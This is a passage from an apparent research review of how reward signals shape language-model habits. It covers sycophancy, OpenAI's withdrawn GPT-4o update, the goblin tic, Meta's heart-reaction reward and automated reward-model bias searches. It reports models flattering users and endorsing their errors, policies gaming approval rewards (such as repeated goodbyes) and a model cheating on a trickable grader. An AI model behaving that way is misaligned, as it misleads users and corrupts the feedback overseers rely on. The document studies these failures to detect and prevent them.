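Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why annotators would prefer an answer that endorses a mistake. Annotators may choose the kinder or more supportive reply even if they know that the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the reply that matches their own opinion.

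If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labeling and conjecture that it produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labeling by independent annotators. Thumbs-up ratings in a chat app are author-coupled, and OpenAI used them in a GPT-4o update that became notorious for flattery.

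Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. A good test would have the author of each prompt and a stranger judge the same pairs of replies. The dataset comparison in *From Preference Data to Personalization* offers some indirect support. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users judging replies to their own prompts, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. Preferences in both datasets often favor validation. But datasets also differ in many other ways, including their topics and the models that wrote the replies, so differences in how often they favor validation can't be attributed to who did the rating.

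Using independent annotators would not remove the bias completely. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment were independent, and they still sometimes chose the reply that agreed with the user. Many misconceptions are also widespread, so an independent annotator may well share the user's mistake.

The usual check on annotators, whether they agree with one another, can't detect a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about bias that comes from the condition annotators are in while they work. Annotators who work under the same conditions may all drift in the same direction and still agree with one another. The argument applies equally to a misconception that annotators share.

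### Penalizing agreement during training

If developers can't remove the bias from the data, they can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that prevents training from making agreement with false claims more common. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the claim and 0 otherwise. On prompts with a false claim, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

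where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its corrections. Without the penalty, training multiplies the total weight of agreeing answers by m₁ and that of corrections by m₀. The penalty multiplies the first by a further e^(−βλ), and the formula chooses λ so that the two factors are equal. Agreement then stays at its original frequency. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

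The resulting policy satisfies this condition while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy that training without the penalty would have produced. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers, or among answers that correct the user.

The right penalty, λ, depends on the pressure. In the numerical example above, λ is about 0.47 at β = 0.3 and zero at β = 1, so subtracting the average gap of 0.75 would be excessive in both cases.

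This correction only prevents training from increasing agreement with false claims, so if the base policy agrees with 30% of them, the corrected policy will too. It also requires a way to recognize false claims in prompts and agreement in answers, which can be difficult when an answer endorses a claim only by implication. During training, the policy may learn to agree with the user in ways the detector misses. Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with a single penalty for all false-claim prompts. They have not tested either version in training.

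Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a practical version of the idea. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to detect sycophancy inside the reward model. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score S from the reward R:

$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on about 400 examples of multiple-choice answers, replies to open questions, and comments on poems. In some of the examples, they labeled agreement as sycophantic only when both the user and the assistant were wrong, so that the probe wouldn't learn to penalize agreement with true statements. They chose the penalty weight λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward did among comments on the same poem, rather than using a formula for the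 smallest sufficient penalty.

They tested feedback sycophancy by asking OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, to comment on 300 poems. For each poem, the user either gave no opinion, claimed to like it or claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether the comment was more positive when the user gave an opinion than when the user gave none. The score was how often this happened when the user claimed to like the poem minus how often it happened when the user claimed to dislike it, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about zero.

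When the reward model UltraRM picked the best of up to 32 comments, the difference grew with the number of comments, whereas with the corrected reward it shrank. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments remained useful. The non-sycophantic poem comments in the probe's examples were always neutral, so the penalty may have favored bland comments as well as independent ones.

With another reward model, Starling-RM, best-of-N selection by the ordinary score already made the comments clearly less sycophantic, and the probe correction reduced sycophancy further. Yet Starling-LM, which was trained from OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The best-of-N results would not have predicted this increase, though it may be noise because the comparison used only 100 poems.

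Papadatos and Freedman suggest that learning only from AI-generated preferences may have kept Starling-RM from favoring sycophancy. They also point out that the model that generated those preferences was itself sycophantic, and that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn the bias. AI judgments don't generally protect against sycophancy, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose sycophantic answers more often than people did.

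### Praise without a false claim

Most of this evidence concerns agreement with the user, which differs somewhat from flattery. A model can correct every factual error and still tell each user that their question is brilliant. Shapira and colleagues analyze only agreement with false claims, but note that other researchers also count emotional validation and unearned praise as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic behaviors as causally separate. If they are, a reward model could favor one without favoring the others.

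The poem tests come closer to measuring flattery, but they measure whether feedback follows the user's stated opinion. A model that called every poem a masterpiece would score about zero, because its comments wouldn't depend on what the user said. A model could also score highly without flattering users, by harshly criticizing poems they said they disliked.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures flattery more directly, as praise beyond what the situation warrants. Under this definition, the masterpiece comments are sycophantic unless the poems deserve them, and a lack of praise is never sycophantic. But there is no answer key for how much praise a piece of work deserves. Two experienced classroom teachers who judged the responses independently agreed with each other more than with the study's labels.

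The covariance formula applies to praise as well as agreement, so a developer could compare the average reward of over-praising responses from the base policy with that of restrained ones. None of the studies here made that comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest when they found that their reward models chose sycophantic answers no more often than people did, but they didn't train a policy.

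## Two ChatGPT habits traced to reward signals

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A year later, the company explained why several of its newer models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI traced both habits to reward signals. Most of the evidence on style and sycophancy comes from small models in laboratories, whereas these two habits reached the public in one of the most widely used AI products. But OpenAI has published much less about them than a research paper would, so readers have to trust the company for parts of both explanations.

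### What changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. It explains that OpenAI fine-tunes each new version on example answers, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Teams develop and test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into a single model.

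The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

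This explanation is plausible, given the laboratory evidence that reward models can favor agreement, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals, their average scores for agreeing and disagreeing answers, or how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. It also did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have been the most direct test.

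In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so the April update may have put these ratings to a new use rather than introduced them.

### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, in math, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used in launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

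OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behavior with that of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it. But the tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A policy that has learned to get thumbs-ups through flattery should also get them in an A/B test, so the good result was weak evidence that the new reward was harmless.

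The last check was an informal one that OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

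Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the decision for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to a passage of the article quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, engineers created many versions of the update and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing HH on this basis amounts to best-of-N selection among whole models, with user behavior as the score. This would have added to any pressure to please users that the thumbs signal had already applied.

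According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This conflicts with OpenAI's claim that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts agree that some staff noticed a problem and that OpenAI gave more weight to the user data. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) took the reliance on vibe checks as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes", though in this case they were a better guide than the measurements.

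OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had sycophancy problems, so the April changes can't have been the only cause.

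Afterward, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioral problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. Both checks happen after training. The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in the feedback it uses, but neither account mentions measuring what a reward signal favors before training on it. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI research group at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that the problem needed more than a quick fix.

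### How reward signals interact

OpenAI's explanation depends on how several signals combine. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted sum of signals r₁, r₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Covariances add up in the same way, so under weak pressure the frequency of a trait g changes by

$$E_\beta[g] - E[g] \;\approx\; \beta \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{Cov}(g, r_k)$$

In an invented example, the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores agreeing answers 0.4 lower than corrections on average, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the combined score gap is −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, and training makes agreement less common. With a weight of 0.8, the gap is +0.08, and training makes agreement more common. A developer who inspected the thumbs signal would find the same preference for agreement in both cases, but its effect on the policy depends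 on the weights and the other signal.

By the same arithmetic, changes that each pass their tests alone can cause a problem together. If the gap starts at −0.4 and each of three changes raises it by 0.15, any two bring it to −0.1, but all three bring it to +0.05.

A new signal can also weaken an old one without opposing it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, and adding a second signal with the same spread as the first, but uncorrelated with it, makes that standard deviation about 1.41 times as large. The first signal then pushes the policy about 29% less hard. If the policy was already sycophantic after fine-tuning, and the first signal had been reducing this, more of the sycophancy would survive, even though the new signal neither rewards nor penalizes agreement. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used or how it scaled the signals, so this is only one way the primary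 signal could have lost influence.

Under stronger pressure, knowing every signal's average gap and weight isn't enough. In the next example, half of the base policy's answers agree with the user, and both signals have a weight of 1.

| Share of all answers | Type | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Agrees | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 25% | Agrees | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 25% | Corrects | +1 | −1 | 0 |
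| 25% | Corrects | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Each signal gives agreeing and correcting answers exactly the same mix of scores, so optimizing either signal alone would leave agreement at 50%, however strong the optimization. Optimizing the total at β = 1 raises agreement to 79%, because every answer that scores high on both signals is an agreeing one. Inspecting one signal at a time could not reveal this problem, though real signals are unlikely to be so neatly arranged.

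The remedy is to score the base policy's own responses with the complete reward, at the weights planned for training, and to examine the highest scores as well as the average gap. The main difficulty is timing, because a measurement made before changes to the model are combined may no longer apply afterward. Adding memory gives the model more opinions to agree with, and new fine-tuning data changes the base policy.

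### Meta's test of a user-feedback reward

Meta has published an experiment in which training runs differ only in the weight given to user feedback. OpenAI's account includes no such experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or Love Reaction, that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data.

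They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with iterative best-of-four selection. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on the Love reward varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love Reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
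| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

(The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 0.7% to 19%.)

The policies became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the policy sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one example it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. That version also received the most hearts from real users, so, as with GPT-4o, a live test that measured approval favored the policy that pursued approval most.

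Han and colleagues inspected the Love reward model before using it. They made sure that its scores had little correlation with length, which correctly predicted that training would have little effect on length. The average length of the trained policies' replies changed by no more than 2%. They also found that the reward model sometimes scored appropriate refusals too low. They relied on the safety reward to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both Love-trained versions.

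The goodbyes could also have been predicted. Han and colleagues report that the replies the trained reward model scored highly were often farewells, though they don't say whether they noticed this before training the policies. They also scored ten earlier models with the Love reward model, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts those models received in live tests. This check could not have revealed the habit, because an average score can predict that users will give more hearts without showing what the policy will do to get them.

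Unlike in the GPT-4o update, each of Meta's reward models scored answers to its own set of prompts, so their signals were never combined on a single response. But the signals had competing effects on the same policy, and the falling helpfulness score shows that this was enough to do harm.

### Where the goblins came from

The second habit was much less harmful. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins its account in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

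Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes examples collected from users, such as the remark "because ovens are filthy little goblins." This time, OpenAI looked at which conversations the creatures appeared in. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, added a system prompt asking for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

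The system prompt alone could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more whimsical metaphors. But the mentions had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow the personality prompts.

OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the rewards for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for answers containing neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

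This reward gap compares natural responses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the creature words. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal existed to reward playfulness. Counterfactual pairs, such as the same joke with a goblin and with a badly behaved toddler, would have shown whether the signal favored the creatures themselves. If it rewarded playfulness in general, it could produce a different habit once the goblins were gone. OpenAI removed the signal, so it didn't have to settle the question.

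The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure the size of the gap, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, which could be 21, with 16 showing the preference. Assuming the datasets are independent, a signal with no preference would reach at least 16 of 21 about 1% of the time, and OpenAI compared several signals, which makes it more likely that one would do so by chance. The audit is more convincing together with the traffic data, which pointed to the same personality before anyone examined the rewards.

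### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in responses without that prompt. When the company tracked mentions during training, their rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

There was no reward for creatures without the prompt, so the formula for the optimized policy, which treats each prompt separately, predicts no change there. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made for one can change its answers to others. The equal proportions suggest that the effect on other prompts was about as large as if the reward had applied to them too.

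This kind of spread is easy to miss. If mentions rose tenfold under the Nerdy prompt, from 0.5% to 5% of responses, then a rate 78 times lower without that prompt would rise from about 0.006% to 0.06%. An evaluation with a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably find no goblins before or after the increase. But responses without the Nerdy prompt would still contain a third of all mentions, because they outnumber Nerdy ones by 39 to 1.

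The habit also spread through fine-tuning data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. Once the reward had made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning on them made the model more likely to mention goblins, including in answers that might later be reused. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

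OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The report doesn't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of the reward signal, which may still have been in use when GPT-5.5's training began.

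As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people discovered the instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and that OpenAI published its explanation after they started discussing it.

### When a habit stays with its prompt

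Motivated by ChatGPT's goblin habit, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that mention goblins, always under the same system prompt, and then counted goblin mentions under other prompts.

How far the goblin habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others. When the training prompt instead described a playful mentor, much like OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

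Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to this default changes behavior under all prompts, while training under a more distinctive prompt has a local effect. Before any fine-tuning, they measured each system prompt's distance from the default by comparing the model's average internal activity with and without the prompt. Across four habits and 15 prompts, this distance correlated with how narrowly a habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. A developer could therefore roughly forecast spread before training, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the distance only ranks prompts and can't predict how far a given habit will spread.

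If this theory is right, a reward tied to the Nerdy prompt should have mostly affected answers under that prompt, but OpenAI saw a wider effect. Another of the experiments suggests why. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then trained it again under a distinctive one, the difference between that prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's fine-tuning loop could have had a similar effect if the recycled answers trained the default persona on goblins before the next round of Nerdy training.

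Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more than imitation does. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen on coding problems with a grader it could trick. Qwen cheated on 50% of problems under the training prompt and on 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. This result is only loosely comparable to the goblin result, since the habit and the training prompt both differed.

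They also limited the spread by penalizing the model during training for departing from its original behavior when no system prompt was present. With this penalty, the share of Llama's answers containing goblins under other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding test, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt, and the model kept its accuracy gains. An ordinary KL penalty on the training prompts also stopped the cheating, but it prevented most of the improvement in accuracy.

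### What an earlier inspection could have found

The two habits would have posed different problems for a developer inspecting reward signals in advance. GPT-4o's sycophancy was an obvious trait to test for, since researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it. Predicting how the reward signals would balance was harder. A test of the thumbs signal alone might well have revealed a preference for agreement, but the developer could reasonably have expected the primary signal to outweigh it, as OpenAI believes it had done before.

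The Nerdy signal's preference was easy to measure because searching for two words was enough to sort the answers. But before November 2025 nobody had a reason to search for those words, and only an automated search for unknown preferences might have found them. Even someone who saw the high scores might not have objected, because the signal was supposed to reward playful answers, including one that mentioned a goblin. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was repetition across responses, which a reward model can't penalize if it scores each response on its own.

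OpenAI had one good opportunity to audit its reward signals in November, when it knew which words to test and could have compared the rewards of answers with and without them as easily as it did months later. The audit would have come too late for GPT-5.1, but OpenAI could have used the results to predict the behavior of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A developer that reuses some reward signals from one model to the next can check those signals for each model's odd habits before training its successor.

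OpenAI made both diagnoses itself, after training. Nobody outside the company has the reward signals, so independent work, such as that by Meta and by Zhao and colleagues, can show only that the proposed mechanisms are realistic. In response to the goblin report, Mother Jones objected that OpenAI was lobbying for less regulation while admitting that it was still learning how its models work.

OpenAI says the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing model behavior, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly that it checks reward signals for unwanted preferences before training on them. Its closest later statement, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), covers tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehavior it has already observed. Employees flag possible incidents, and safety teams investigate them and decide whether to make them public, according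 to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

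## Searching a reward model for biases nobody has listed

Someone has to suspect that a reward model favors length, bold text or sycophancy before they can test for it. Nobody suspected a preference for goblins until they had begun turning up in ChatGPT's answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tried to remove this limitation by having language models propose the traits as well as test for them. Their search needs only a reward model's scores, so a developer could run it before training a policy.

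### What counts as a bias

For each trait A, Wang and colleagues measure the bias strength R(A), which is the average reward difference across counterfactual pairs. J(A) is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge picks the version with the trait, counting a tie as half. The trait is a bias if

$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of people. A preference that the reward model and the judge share, such as one for correct answers, doesn't count as a bias.

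Wang and colleagues test for biases with counterfactual pairs. They considered using the reward gap between natural responses, but rejected it because a rare trait may not appear in any sample. Counterfactual pairs let them test traits that no model has yet produced. However, forecasting a policy's behavior requires the reward gap between natural responses.

They also searched within narrow topics, since a reward model may favor a trait only for certain requests. A check of familiar formats on Skywork-V2-8B showed why this matters. This reward model is built on Llama 3.1 8B and ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The table shows how much each format changed the model's score on average.

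| | 512 prompts of many kinds | 64 requests for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Link | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamation | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Lists gained more than any other format on how-to requests, but a developer who tested them only on the broad mixture would have found no preference.

### How the search works

For the search, Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dreams and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate prompts for each.

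1. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, along with their scores, and proposes traits that high-scoring answers have more often. It doesn't know that the scores come from a reward model, because that might lead it to list well-known biases. The scores are also reversed, so it believes it is looking for features of bad answers. After similar proposals are merged, 64 candidates remain.
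3. GPT-5 mini adds each trait to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge compares them.
4. A filter drops up to 40% of the candidates for low reward and up to 30% because the judge likes them. The search keeps the 16 that offer the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the new candidates go through the same tests. After five rounds, ten remain for each topic.

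Wang and colleagues tested the search's final candidates on new prompts. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each rewrote the answers, because a side effect of one rewriter might not appear with the others. To pass, a candidate had to meet both halves of the definition with statistical significance after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. The researchers then removed duplicates and traits that people wouldn't object to, which left 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics.

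A final test used another set of unseen prompts and a stricter threshold of 0.01. The p-value for each trait was twice the median of the three rewriters' p-values, so a trait could pass only if at least two rewriters supported it. Of the 17 candidates, the reward model's preference held up for 13, the judge's objection for 12, and both for 10. The last column below shows how many of the sampled answers had the trait before any rewriting.

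| Confirmed bias of Skywork-V2-8B | Topic | Already present |
|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.6% |
| Explanations in parentheses after technical terms | AI consciousness | 5.5% |
| Claim to "continuously learn" from interactions | AI consciousness | 10.2% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Politics | 0.4% |
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 0.0% |
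| Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | Conspiracy theories | 33.1% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 6.0% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 16.5% |
| Checklist for reporting the behavior | Unethical requests | 0.0% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 5.5% |

Some of these are plain errors. For example, someone who asks how to sneak into a concert shouldn't get a list of the mistakes that give people away. Others are debatable, such as the suggestion to talk to a professional, which some people would welcome.

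The paper's examples also suggest that the reward model may simply score fuller refusals higher, whatever the added text says. Many of the original answers were bare refusals. One was "I can't help with that", and its rewrite added a sentence about seeking support. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer makes it much longer.

Wang and colleagues compared each original answer with a single rewrite and did not use the double-rewrite correction from *RATE*, so some of the measured effects may come from side effects that all three rewriters share. An LLM grader gave most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the trait, but this reassurance still relies on a model's judgment.

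### Triple spaces and invented details

The preference for triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues most. The search found it in three steps, starting from one sampled answer that happened to contain a typo.

| Trait | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
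| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two traits, so a search that immediately dropped every trait with a negative score would have stopped there. This search continued because its filter limits how many candidates it removes in each round. The last step halved the gain in reward, but the judge then objected in nearly every case, which counts as progress in a search for traits that raise the reward and that the judge objects to. Skywork-V2-8B favored triple spaces on most but not all of the conversational topics.

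The preference for invented details is easier to imagine in a chatbot. The prompts in this topic ask about plausible events that never happened. When a user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction, one rewritten answer added that the newspaper's editor, "Jane Doe", had said "That's false."

After the search turned up these invented quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader trait by hand: specific false details about the event that aren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 (± 0.51). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of that size corresponds to a predicted chance of about 93% that people would choose the fabricated version, but the judge preferred it in only 15.6% of pairs. The rewriters weren't allowed to change whether an answer complied or refused, so the gain can't come from turning refusals into answers.

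Wen and colleagues reported that policies become more convincing during RLHF. Wang and colleagues speculate that preferences like this one may be part of the reason, but they haven't tested this because they did not train a policy against Skywork-V2-8B.

They also warn that a policy may never learn some of these biases, since the text involved can be very far from what the policy normally writes. Triple spaces are the obvious example. None of the sampled answers had them, and training can't reinforce a trait that never appears. Praise for vigilance was already in a third of the answers about conspiracy theories. If its reward gap were the same as that of the unsourced quotation, weak optimization would raise its frequency about 14 times as much in percentage points. (The rates come from a mixture of six models, so a developer would have to measure them again on the actual base policy.)

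### What the search can miss

An audit's recall is the share of real biases it finds. Nobody has a complete list of a reward model's biases, so Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three traits that a program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. For each trait, they added a bonus to the reward of answers that had it and subtracted the same amount in a second copy of the reward model, which served as the judge. They also added random noise to both. They then checked whether the language model in the proposal step suggested the trait.

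It often did, even when the noise almost hid the bonus. This is less impressive than it sounds because Wang and colleagues infer that the language model didn't strictly limit itself to traits that separated high scores from low ones. It may partly have listed whatever stood out in the answers, which would work well for finding headers and lists but less well for finding a strange habit.

Recall depended heavily on how common the trait was, and was highest when substantial shares of the answers had it and lacked it. Light optimization also changes such traits the most, so the proposal step is probably best at finding the biases that would affect a policy soonest. Rare traits have to come from the variations in later rounds. When Wang and colleagues tested 320 candidates in total, five rounds worked better than three, and three worked better than testing all 320 at once. But they ran each version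 only once, and each recall estimate used only ten trials.

An alternative to reading a reward model's answers is to search inside the model. Riggs and Brinkmann used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features that affect the reward in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They had low expectations for finding spurious features this way across a large dataset, because their implementation had missed some features that mattered. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders at first, but had less success than with their final method.

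The search also misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because J(A) is then above 0.5 and the search discards the trait. This could easily happen with flattery, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three other LLM judges chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. The search found nothing in the topics where users asked for criticism of their own writing, wanted emotional support or strongly believed a misconception. Perhaps Skywork-V2-8B doesn't favor flattery there, or perhaps the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favors it too.

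Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and well aligned. They also reviewed the final candidates themselves, but this review could only remove false alarms. To find biases the judge shares with the reward model, people would have to rate some of the traits the search discarded.

### Testing whether a preference survives small changes

A reward model can also fail by changing its preference for no good reason. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for this fragility. For a pair of responses with a known winner, it defines the reward model's confidence as the Bradley–Terry probability that the winner beats the loser. The audit alters the prompt or the responses, recalculates the confidence, and records the drop. A drop from 90% to 60% doesn't affect accuracy, because the reward model still picks the winner, but the audit counts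 it as damage. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops.

To rule out chance, Zang and colleagues use a permutation test. If an alteration had no systematic effect, each loss would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they randomly flip the signs of the losses B times. If k of the B results are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). A further correction limits the expected share of false alarms when one audit tests many alterations.

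Twenty-six reward models were tested with ten alterations to their inputs. Five change the prompt, such as by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five change the responses, such as by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text. On chat questions, confidence fell significantly for 22 of the 26 models under at least one alteration. Synonyms and translation had the most effect, with effect sizes of 0.45 and 0.55 respectively for Skywork-V2-8B.

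These tests don't show what a reward model favors. In the formal definition, an alteration applies to both responses, so a bonus for lists would cancel out if both became lists. The test also flags only drops in confidence, so it doesn't flag Skywork-V2-8B for becoming more confident when the responses were longer or more structured. Reward Auditor can't discover an unlisted bias either, because people chose its ten alterations in advance.

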